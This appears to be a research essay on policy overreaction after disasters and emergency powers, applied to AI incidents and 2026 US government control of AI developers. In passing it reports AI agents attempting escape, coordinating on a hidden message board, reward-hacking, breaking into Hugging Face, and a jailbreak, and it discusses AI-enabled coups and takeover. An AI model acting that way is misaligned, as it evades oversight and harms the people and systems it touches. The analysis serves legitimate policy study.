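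The death toll does not prove that the evacuation was a mistake, because nobody knew in the first days how much radiation would escape. But moving frail patients in a hurry is hard to defend. Cancers from low doses of radiation usually take years to appear, so elderly patients had the least to gain from leaving quickly, and the journey was most dangerous for them.

Japan shut down its other reactors over the following year and burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less electricity because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

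The government also asked people to save electricity, for example by using fans instead of air conditioning. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, especially on extremely hot days. The news site Context reports the paper's estimate of 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. That would be more than 38,000 deaths in total, about twice as many as the earthquake and tsunami caused.

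However, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, found the opposite. They compared how strongly hot weather raised mortality before and after the earthquake. In the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most, heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent. In Tokyo, hot days with larger electricity savings were not significantly deadlier than other hot days.

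The two studies are hard to reconcile. Kim and colleagues had data for only two summers after the accident, and people may have been more careful in the heat for other reasons, which would hide any harm from using less air conditioning. The comparison between regions by He and Tanaka should account better for nationwide changes, but the disagreement still makes the figure of 7,710 uncertain.

Closing reactors caused only part of the shortage, because the earthquake had also wrecked several power stations. Some people would have had to go without air conditioning even if Japan had kept every undamaged reactor running.

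### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's reaction was more clearly political, since the tsunami had not damaged any German power stations. Within months of the accident, the government permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable power. They then ran the model once with the reactors closed and once with them open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

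An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), estimated the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, which is a reason not to take the exact number too seriously. That version attributed 1,100 deaths a year to the phase-out, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*.

Germany added enough wind, solar and other renewable power to replace the closed reactors, but without the closures that power could have replaced coal instead. Germany may also have built renewables faster because it was closing reactors. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, writes that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after allowing for this. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have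 in the long term. That is a fair criticism of using the study to plan future energy policy, but it does not reduce the number of deaths the phase-out caused.

Other estimates also attribute deaths to the closures, but their totals vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts the total at 5,800. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000, assuming that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost nuclear power until 2023, although Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced much of it.

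The closures also had benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. Suppose a serious accident would cost €300 billion. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, closing about ten reactors would be worthwhile if it prevented one such accident every 38 to 100 years, or one per 380 to 1,000 years of running a single reactor. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. By this rough calculation, German reactors would have had to be about 7 to 18 times as dangerous as the average for the closures to be worthwhile.

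### Harm on a smaller scale than a global catastrophe

Neither reaction came close to a global catastrophe. Even the figure of 4.5 million deaths in the wars after September 11 is less than 0.1% of the world's population. A reaction that killed a tenth of humanity would be nearly 180 times as deadly.

The two cases therefore show that a reaction can greatly multiply the harm from an event, but they are not evidence that a reaction could cause human extinction. There is also no standard multiplier to apply to AI. The wars killed about 1,500 times as many people as the attacks, but that ratio can't be used to estimate deaths from a reaction to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in killed no one. How far governments go depends less on how many people have died than on what they fear will happen next and what means they have to prevent it. A reaction would probably have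 to involve nuclear weapons or a very long shutdown of power and networks to kill a large share of humanity.

### Why governments overreact

In *Policy overreaction*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2012) uses the term for policies that impose excessive costs on society. He attributes these policies to overconfidence, because people trust their intuitions too much. He classifies cases by whether the event was good or bad and by whether policymakers overestimated their information or judged it accurately. A government can therefore understand a threat correctly and still overreact to it.

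Maor's definition of overreaction includes costs that are excessive only in people's perception. This makes the label easy to abuse, because opponents of almost any policy think it costs too much. A safer test is whether the costs exceeded the benefits, given the size of the threat and what officials could have known at the time. By that test, closing German reactors looks more like an overreaction than the first days of the Fukushima evacuation do.

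One cause of overreaction is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and mostly ignore how likely it is. Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risk" for unlikely events that kill many people at once. Preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, but the deaths came one at a time, so few people avoided hospitals for fear of these errors.

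Alarm can also reinforce itself, a process Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples, so when someone voices alarm, others find the danger more plausible and voice alarm too. Doubters may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. *Policy Bubbles* extends this idea to government, describing overreactions that herd behaviour can sustain for a long time before they collapse.

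In Germany, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests after the Fukushima accident, which fits this account. But German opposition to nuclear power went back to the 1970s, and in a 2015 survey 81 per cent of residents still supported the phase-out. A cascade may explain why the government changed course so quickly, but a passing panic would not explain support four years later. Deschenes suggests that the phase-out stayed popular partly because people remember Chernobyl but cannot tell which deaths a particular coal plant caused.

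Officials also want to avoid blame. Everyone will know who failed if they do too little and terrorists strike again, but if they do too much, the harm is spread over millions of people and nobody can prove the measures were unnecessary. As with a shutdown, how probable an attack must be before they act depends on how bad each error would be. If acting needlessly and waiting too long would do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. But a minister who would get only a tenth as much blame for acting needlessly as for waiting too long would act at 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9 per cent.

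Fear usually doesn't point to a specific policy, so frightened governments often adopt a plan that somebody has already prepared. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes need a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. The German government elected in 1998 negotiated an end to nuclear power by 2022. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures, then returned to a version of the older plan after Fukushima. Invading Iraq was also an existing idea, which September 11 made politically possible. A plan chosen this way may have little to do with the event, and its supporters have no reason to point that out.

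### Disasters that led to safer rules

Some disasters made people safer. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. Engineers traced the fire to a probable wiring fault, and the pure oxygen in the cabin made it much worse. NASA changed its methods, and six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. American investigators examine every airliner crash in similar detail, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours.

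The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led American power companies to set up a body through which they inspected each other's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied this arrangement. Three Mile Island also contributed to cancelled reactors and higher costs, so although it improved safety, it may have kept coal plants running longer.

International agreements are harder to get. The table compares what followed five well-known shocks.

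| Shock | Conditions at the time | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost no harm abroad; the United States could fix its own rules | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN body was already preparing a treaty, and industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals | Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders and clearly came from a Soviet reactor; a trusted UN agency could draft rules | Two treaties within five months |
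| Fukushima, 2011 | The same UN agency existed, but most of the harm was in Japan | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid, from 2019 | Harm everywhere, but a dispute over the origin and rivalry between the United States and China | A treaty in 2025, without the United States or any direct means of enforcement |

Agreements came fastest when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments had reasons to cooperate, and an institution and a remedy were ready. In the ozone case, much of this groundwork came before the shock. Scientists warned about the chemicals in 1974, and the industry fought regulation for about a decade. By the time the ozone hole made the danger vivid, the manufacturer DuPont had profitable alternatives and supported a ban.

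This pattern is plausible, but five hand-picked cases are weak evidence for it. An explanation with about as many conditions as cases could fit almost any set of outcomes afterwards. The pattern would be more convincing if it predicted the result of a new disaster.

Fukushima led Germany to close reactors that had not failed, but it did not lead to binding international rules on reactor safety. A single event can therefore cause an overreaction in one place and very little response in another.

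### Possible reactions to an AI episode

*Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers cannot learn from accidents as NASA did, because they don't understand their systems well enough to find the fault. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded complex cheating, which is a better diagnosis than the argument would lead us to expect. But in September one of its agents tried to escape even though its training had penalised such attempts.

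The same page predicts that people will get used to AI incidents. A model occasionally tries to escape in an artificial test and fails, and commentators find reasons to dismiss it. When a later model tries a little harder, it is no longer news. OpenAI's staff reacted somewhat like this in May and June, when they saw that agents were using a hidden message board and let the tests continue. Repeated small failures that hurt nobody therefore make people more likely to react too little.

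Fear of another attack has the opposite effect if the first one killed people. The players in RAND's exercise said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them more aggressive. Engineers may be unable to prove that they have found the last copy of an AI agent, just as no government could prove after 2001 that it had found the last terrorist. Officials would then have no obvious point at which to end their emergency measures, and they would strongly fear being blamed for ending them too early.

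An unclear cause could lead to either mistake. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory accident. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest virus research, but most of that research continued, and the subject became more political. Similarly, if nobody could show whether an AI system had acted by itself or a person had directed it, its developer could plausibly resist new rules. A government that already suspected a rival might punish that rival on weak evidence.

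People are more likely to react to the wrong thing when the suspects are foreign, because anger at a country can replace interest in how the software failed. If a runaway agent appeared to come from China, American politicians might respond with sanctions or military threats and leave American laboratories free to build similar agents.

Even if everyone agreed that AI was responsible, they might choose the wrong remedy. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the country quickly needed better AI to defend against the next attack. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use the same attack to pass their ban, even if the model involved was not especially advanced. The outcome would depend partly on who had already drafted a bill.

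These cases suggest that people will usually react too little to a harmless episode at a domestic company, and are likely to react too much to a deadly one with foreign suspects, partly against the wrong target. The reaction to the July break-in fits the first prediction, although OpenAI itself did take some action. No AI episode has yet tested the second.

The damage would also depend on what people used instead of the AI system they feared. If a government banned a well-guarded model after an accident, some users might switch to a freely downloadable one with fewer safeguards, much as Germany replaced nuclear power with coal. If hospitals or grid operators had to stop using AI overnight, they might have too few trained staff to do the work without it.

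Gigerenzer recommends telling people the relative risks so they can understand their fear and control it better. This requires few resources and might help after an AI episode too, but Spain's experience suggests that a safe alternative matters more. Spaniards were also afraid after the Madrid bombings and avoided trains for two months, but road deaths did not rise. An organisation that keeps a tested older system ready could likewise switch off a suspect AI system without putting people in danger.

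## Emergency powers that outlast the emergency: the Reichstag fire and later cases

On 27 February 1933 a fire destroyed the debating chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament. Firefighters put it out that night, and police arrested a Dutch militant, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene. The next day the government suspended civil liberties by a decree that stayed in force until 1945. A government that had just contained an AI episode could take similar powers and keep them.

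### How the decree ended a democracy

Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for only four weeks, but many of the powers he needed already existed. Article 48 of the constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend certain rights when public order was in danger, and governments without a majority had relied on it since 1930. In 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen had used it to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, so Hitler's ally Hermann Göring now controlled the Prussian police. On 4 February 1933 Hitler's cabinet restricted the press and let the police ban political meetings, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree*.

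After the fire, the government took these steps:

1. On 28 February President Paul von Hindenburg signed the decree. It suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", so police could hold people without charge, search homes, read letters and close newspapers. It also let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order.
2. Over the following days police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats. In the election on 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote and still needed a coalition partner for a majority.
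3. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that broke the constitution. The Communists had won 81 seats, but their members were in prison, in hiding or barred from the chamber.
4. By the middle of July the Nazis had made themselves the only legal party.

Both measures had formal safeguards, but neither worked. Parliament could revoke an emergency decree, but Hindenburg had dissolved parliament at the start of February, and Hitler's coalition controlled the next one. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years. By then every member of parliament owed his seat to the Nazis, and parliament renewed the act twice before Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

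The government falsely claimed that the fire was part of a Communist plot. Historians still argue about whether van der Lubbe had help. After an AI episode, the evidence about who was responsible would mostly be computer records, and only the government might have access to all of them. Officials could blame domestic opponents, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong.

The fire probably hastened the dictatorship more than it caused it. *When Democracy Breaks* (Fung, Moss and Westad, 2024) compares 11 democratic breakdowns and finds that a long period of erosion almost always came first. In Germany, conservatives hostile to democracy had kept powerful positions since the revolution of 1918. The arrests weren't strictly necessary to pass the Enabling Act, because its 444 votes were just over two-thirds of all 647 members. But that total included votes the government needed from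 the Catholic Centre Party, whose members voted while Nazi stormtroopers were in the hall. Those members might have voted differently if the police had still been bound by the law.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

People remember the Reichstag fire because it ended so badly, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens after a government declares an emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline while it was under a state of emergency.

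The two described an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from Sweden's Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess how democratic each country is. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for economic development, inequality and other factors, they put the increase at 59 per cent. Where a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86 per cent of the time.

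The change from 59 to 75 per cent between editions suggests that the result depends somewhat on how the researchers set up the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase during an emergency would raise that to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

Turkey's state of emergency did lasting damage even though the original threat was over quickly. In July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, which failed within a day. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency and used it to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups. The emergency formally ended in 2018. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* recounts that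 by then Turkey had adopted a new constitution under restricted political debate, which gave the president sweeping powers to rule by decree without a state of emergency.

### Why the correlation overstates the effect

Leaders who already want more power have more reason to declare emergencies, and they would also do more damage to democracy than other leaders even without declaring one. Emergencies and democratic decline can therefore be correlated even if emergencies have no effect.

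In an invented example, 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who want to escape constitutional limits. Each of these 20 countries has a 10 per cent chance of democratic decline in a given year, and each of the other 80 has a 1 per cent chance. Being under an emergency does not change either chance. Leaders in the first group declare emergencies a quarter of the time, and the others do so a tenth of the time.

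| | Under an emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with power-hungry leaders | 5 | 15 |
| Other countries | 8 | 72 |
| Expected declines | 0.58 | 2.22 |
| Share that decline | 4.46% | 2.55% |

In this example, emergencies have no effect, yet countries under one are 75 per cent more likely to suffer democratic decline, the same figure Lührmann and Rooney found. The study's statistical controls only partly solve this problem, because economic figures do not measure a leader's ambitions. The crisis itself may also be to blame, since a civil war could lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways.

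One way around the problem is to look at crises that no leader could have arranged. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared different kinds of emergency in established democracies from 1973 to 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies declared over man-made events inside the country, but not after those declared over natural disasters. If emergency powers were enough to corrupt a government, there would probably be some decline after earthquakes and floods too. Having an enemy to blame seems to matter more, and an AI episode could easily give leaders one.

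The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt are less reassuring about natural disasters. In *Emergencies* (2022), they report that in disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Their sample includes autocracies, where political rights suffered much more, so their result does not directly contradict Peltz's.

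Another approach is to find something that affects how much emergency power leaders have but does not depend on what they want. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* uses the level of detail in a country's constitution, which earlier politicians usually decided. This level of detail serves as an instrumental variable, which works only if it affects the outcome solely through emergency powers. The study's outcome is international conflict, so it leaves the question about democratic decline open. The study also raises the possibility that leaders invite crises to gain emergency powers.

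Emergencies therefore probably do make democratic decline more likely, but by less than 75 per cent. However, *This Time is Different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that many governments issued executive decrees during the pandemic instead of declaring an emergency. A study that counts only declared emergencies would put these countries in the wrong group and understate the harm of emergency-style rule.

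### Emergencies that ended

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined how long civil liberties and institutions took to recover after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly. Others took a long time, and some may never have fully recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

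Covid was the largest test, because at least 125 governments declared emergencies over it. In April 2020 V-Dem rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. Many governments gave their powers up. Italy ended its state of emergency in March 2022, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the same month, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. Hungary, by contrast, had a series of emergencies from 2015 over migration, Covid and the war in Ukraine, some overlapping, and the powers often had nothing to do with the crisis used to justify them. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

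A state of emergency can end while its powers remain. France lifted the one it declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks two years later, but only once parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law. The Patriot Act also did not depend on a state of emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, and less through emergency powers. Equipment for finding copies of an AI agent on private networks could likewise remain after the emergency law ends.

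### Expiry dates, renewal votes and courts

The Roman Republic limited its emergency rulers, called dictators, to six months in office. Modern constitutions have partly returned to such limits. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 19 per cent of constitutions in 1979 limited emergencies to a set period and required the legislature to approve any extension, and that the share was 35.9 per cent by 2017. It also describes the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's proposal that each extension should need a larger majority than the last, so that a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. Even so, *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions devote far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end.

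Legislative control worked in South Korea. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it. Staff and citizens helped members reach the chamber, some soldiers hesitated, and the members voted within hours to end martial law. Yoon later lost his office. The rule would not have helped if the soldiers had sealed the building in time.

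Courts act more slowly than parliaments. Spain's first Covid emergency required parliament to approve an extension every 15 days, and it ended in June 2020. In July 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the lockdown had been unlawful, because such severe limits on movement required a different kind of emergency, which parliament had to authorise in advance. The ruling came too late to help anyone during the lockdown, though it could shape the next emergency. Peltz nevertheless finds less abuse in countries with an independent high court and an opposition that can investigate the government.

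It is hard to measure whether strict rules restrain leaders. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful and found that autocracies broke the rules more often. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely among democracies, and that better rule of law went with a higher risk.

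Part of the explanation may be that stricter rules are easier to break. Spain's lockdown was unlawful even though the government was not trying to end democracy, while the Reichstag Fire Decree used a power that the constitution contained. The legality of an emergency is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Expiry dates and renewal votes probably help, since they force a government to defend its powers in public, but they need a legislature that the government does not control.

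### When a dictatorship becomes an existential catastrophe

Nazi Germany killed many millions of people and started a war that killed tens of millions more. But it lasted only 12 years, and western Germany was a democracy again within four years of its defeat. A regime like this would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that such an "unrecoverable dystopia" could come about even if few people wanted it, because a small group might impose it on everyone else.

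Few past dictatorships came close to permanence. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year would have an even chance of lasting 34 years, but only about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual risk would have to be about 0.07 per cent, or nearly 30 times lower. To reduce the risk that far, a regime would have to remove nearly all the ways in which dictatorships end, which would take more than a somewhat more efficient secret police.

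The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the main internal weakness of totalitarian states has been succession. Stalin and Mao kept their systems intact while they lived, but their successors had less appetite for terror and used less of it. Rival countries also threatened these states, because they could defeat them in war and show their citizens that life was better elsewhere. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country was left.

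These numbers are guesses, but the gap between them makes sense. Fung and colleagues class Germany and Japan as clear cases in which democracy returned only after an outside power defeated the country, and a world government would have no outside power to defeat it.

### How AI might keep a dictatorship in power

Advanced AI could weaken several of the forces that have ended dictatorships or stopped them from forming:

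| What stopped or ended authoritarian rule | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials hesitate | South Korea, 2024 | Automated forces obey whoever controls them |
| Citizens organise or vote against the ruler | India, 1977; Chile, 1988 | Surveillance finds opponents before they can organise |
| The ruler dies and successors change course | Soviet Union after Stalin | AI systems go on enforcing the ruler's wishes |
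| Foreign countries win a war | Germany and Japan, 1945 | A large lead in AI makes the regime too strong to defeat |

The first row may be the most important. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, which is a protection because they can refuse. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without their consent. Surveillance has also required many people. The East German secret police needed tens of thousands of staff to watch 16 million people, whereas an AI system could read everyone's messages for the cost of the electricity and chips.

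In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI systems could store a regime's goals exactly, check copies against one another for errors and carry on indefinitely. A system built to preserve the founder's ideas might not develop the doubts that a human successor may.

An emergency declared over an AI episode would be particularly dangerous because the government would probably ask for control over AI itself. After the Reichstag fire, Hitler gained powers over newspapers and the police. Officials hunting for a runaway agent might demand control of data centres and access to the most capable models, which could make their power last.

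### Reasons to doubt that it would be permanent

A dictator who relied on AI forces would need them to obey. A government that had just declared an emergency because an AI system disobeyed its developers would have good reason to doubt that they would. If it automated its army anyway, an AI takeover might be more likely than a dictatorship. This objection becomes weaker if researchers learn to make AI systems reliably do what their owners want, since such systems would also obey a dictator.

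A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI also has to trust new people, because somebody must maintain the models, chips and power stations. An engineer with the right password could do more damage than a disloyal general. AI systems might eventually do this work too, but the regime would have to survive until then.

Other countries are a larger obstacle to a lasting world dictatorship. An emergency in one country would usually leave democracies and rival dictatorships elsewhere, each with its own AI. One government would have to conquer or dominate the rest, or many governments would have to become dictatorships and stay that way, and an emergency decree in one country does not by itself lead to either. Caplan's much lower estimate for a world of many countries reflects this.

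Predictions that a regime will be permanent also have a poor record. Nazi propaganda promised a thousand-year Reich, but the regime lasted 12 years. After soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, Egypt kept an emergency law in force for more than 30 years, even though the authorities caught and executed the assassins within months. Yet mass protests brought down Sadat's successor in 2011. Democracy returned to Chile and Argentina largely because of domestic pressure. None of these regimes had advanced AI, so the record can't rule out a permanent dictatorship, but the case for one depends almost entirely on technology that nobody has yet used to make a regime permanent.

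Timing could therefore matter a great deal. A twentieth-century government that kept its emergency powers for 20 years would probably still have fallen eventually. A government that does so now might be able to stay in power if AI becomes able to replace soldiers and police during that time.

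## Government control of AI developers in the United States in 2026

A government that wanted to use AI to stay in power would first need control over the companies that build it. The American government gained some of that control in 2026. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models worldwide within hours, although neither had misbehaved. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and members of Congress cited the break-in to argue for permanent powers.

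### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House then drafted an executive order on advanced AI, but President Donald Trump called off the signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly warned him that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system.

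On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to set a secret threshold of hacking ability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

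The Commerce Department intervened ten days later:

1. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of organisations could use it, for cyberdefence.
2. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.
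3. On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that they had appropriate safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.
4. On 30 June the department lifted the controls. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that this followed repeated changes of mind. Both models were back the next day.

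The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets officials impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to such cases. Anthropic would also have struggled to challenge this use of the law in court, because the act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review.

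### What prompted the order

Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

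Sacks described the jailbreak as far more dangerous, close to a working cyberweapon, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official, quoted by Axios and then in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, gave another reason, which was to lock the model down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

All three accounts concern what people could do with the model. Nobody alleged that Fable or Mythos had pursued goals of its own, escaped, or taken access it was not given. The June events were therefore not a contained power-seeking episode, but they show that the government could act against an AI company quickly and on little public evidence.

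It is hard to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, but its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the claim is right, removing Fable did little to protect anyone. The government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation.

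Politics may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The law journal Just Security saw no clear reason for the government to single out Anthropic's models. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said that taking down Anthropic had apparently become a priority for the administration. The order could have had both security and political motives, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell how much each mattered.

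### A licensing system without a licence

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The government approved a general release on 8 July. Later that month, Constantin (2026) concluded in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that power over access was shifting from the companies to the government.

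The framework remained secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains that the government has not even named the participating companies.

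Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, he asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety as well as trade, because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and a secret American rule could end such testing.

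Conner made the main argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but after June every developer knew it could lose its best product if it refused a request. The Cato Institute, which seldom agrees with Conner's organisation about regulation, also describes the arrangement as a disguised licensing system. Both accounts are persuasive. The arrangement is worse than a formal licence in one respect, because a formal licence would normally come with written standards, a deadline and an appeal.

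Conner also describes how a president could abuse the system. Officials might name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and give it early access to a new model, but not the Democrats. They might also approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, worries that officials could first demand safety measures and later demand control over models' output. There is no evidence that any of this has happened, but secrecy would make it hard to detect.

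The June dispute lasted 18 days but had longer-lasting effects. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this may well make AI safer, and Anthropic had cooperated with official testers before. Still, the dispute left the government with more influence, even though no AI system had threatened anyone.

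### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill is another example of a plan that existed before a shock made it popular.

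The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the secretary of homeland security to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but not to get their agreement, before ordering a developer to restrict or shut down a model.

Besides the thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, the bill has several triggers that require no harm. The secretary could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last trigger, read literally, could cover an AI customer-service agent that gave refunds against company policy. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but the secretary would initially decide what is proportionate.

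A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it, and the orders would not expire. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That penalty alone might not deter a very large developer, but the attorney general could also go to court.

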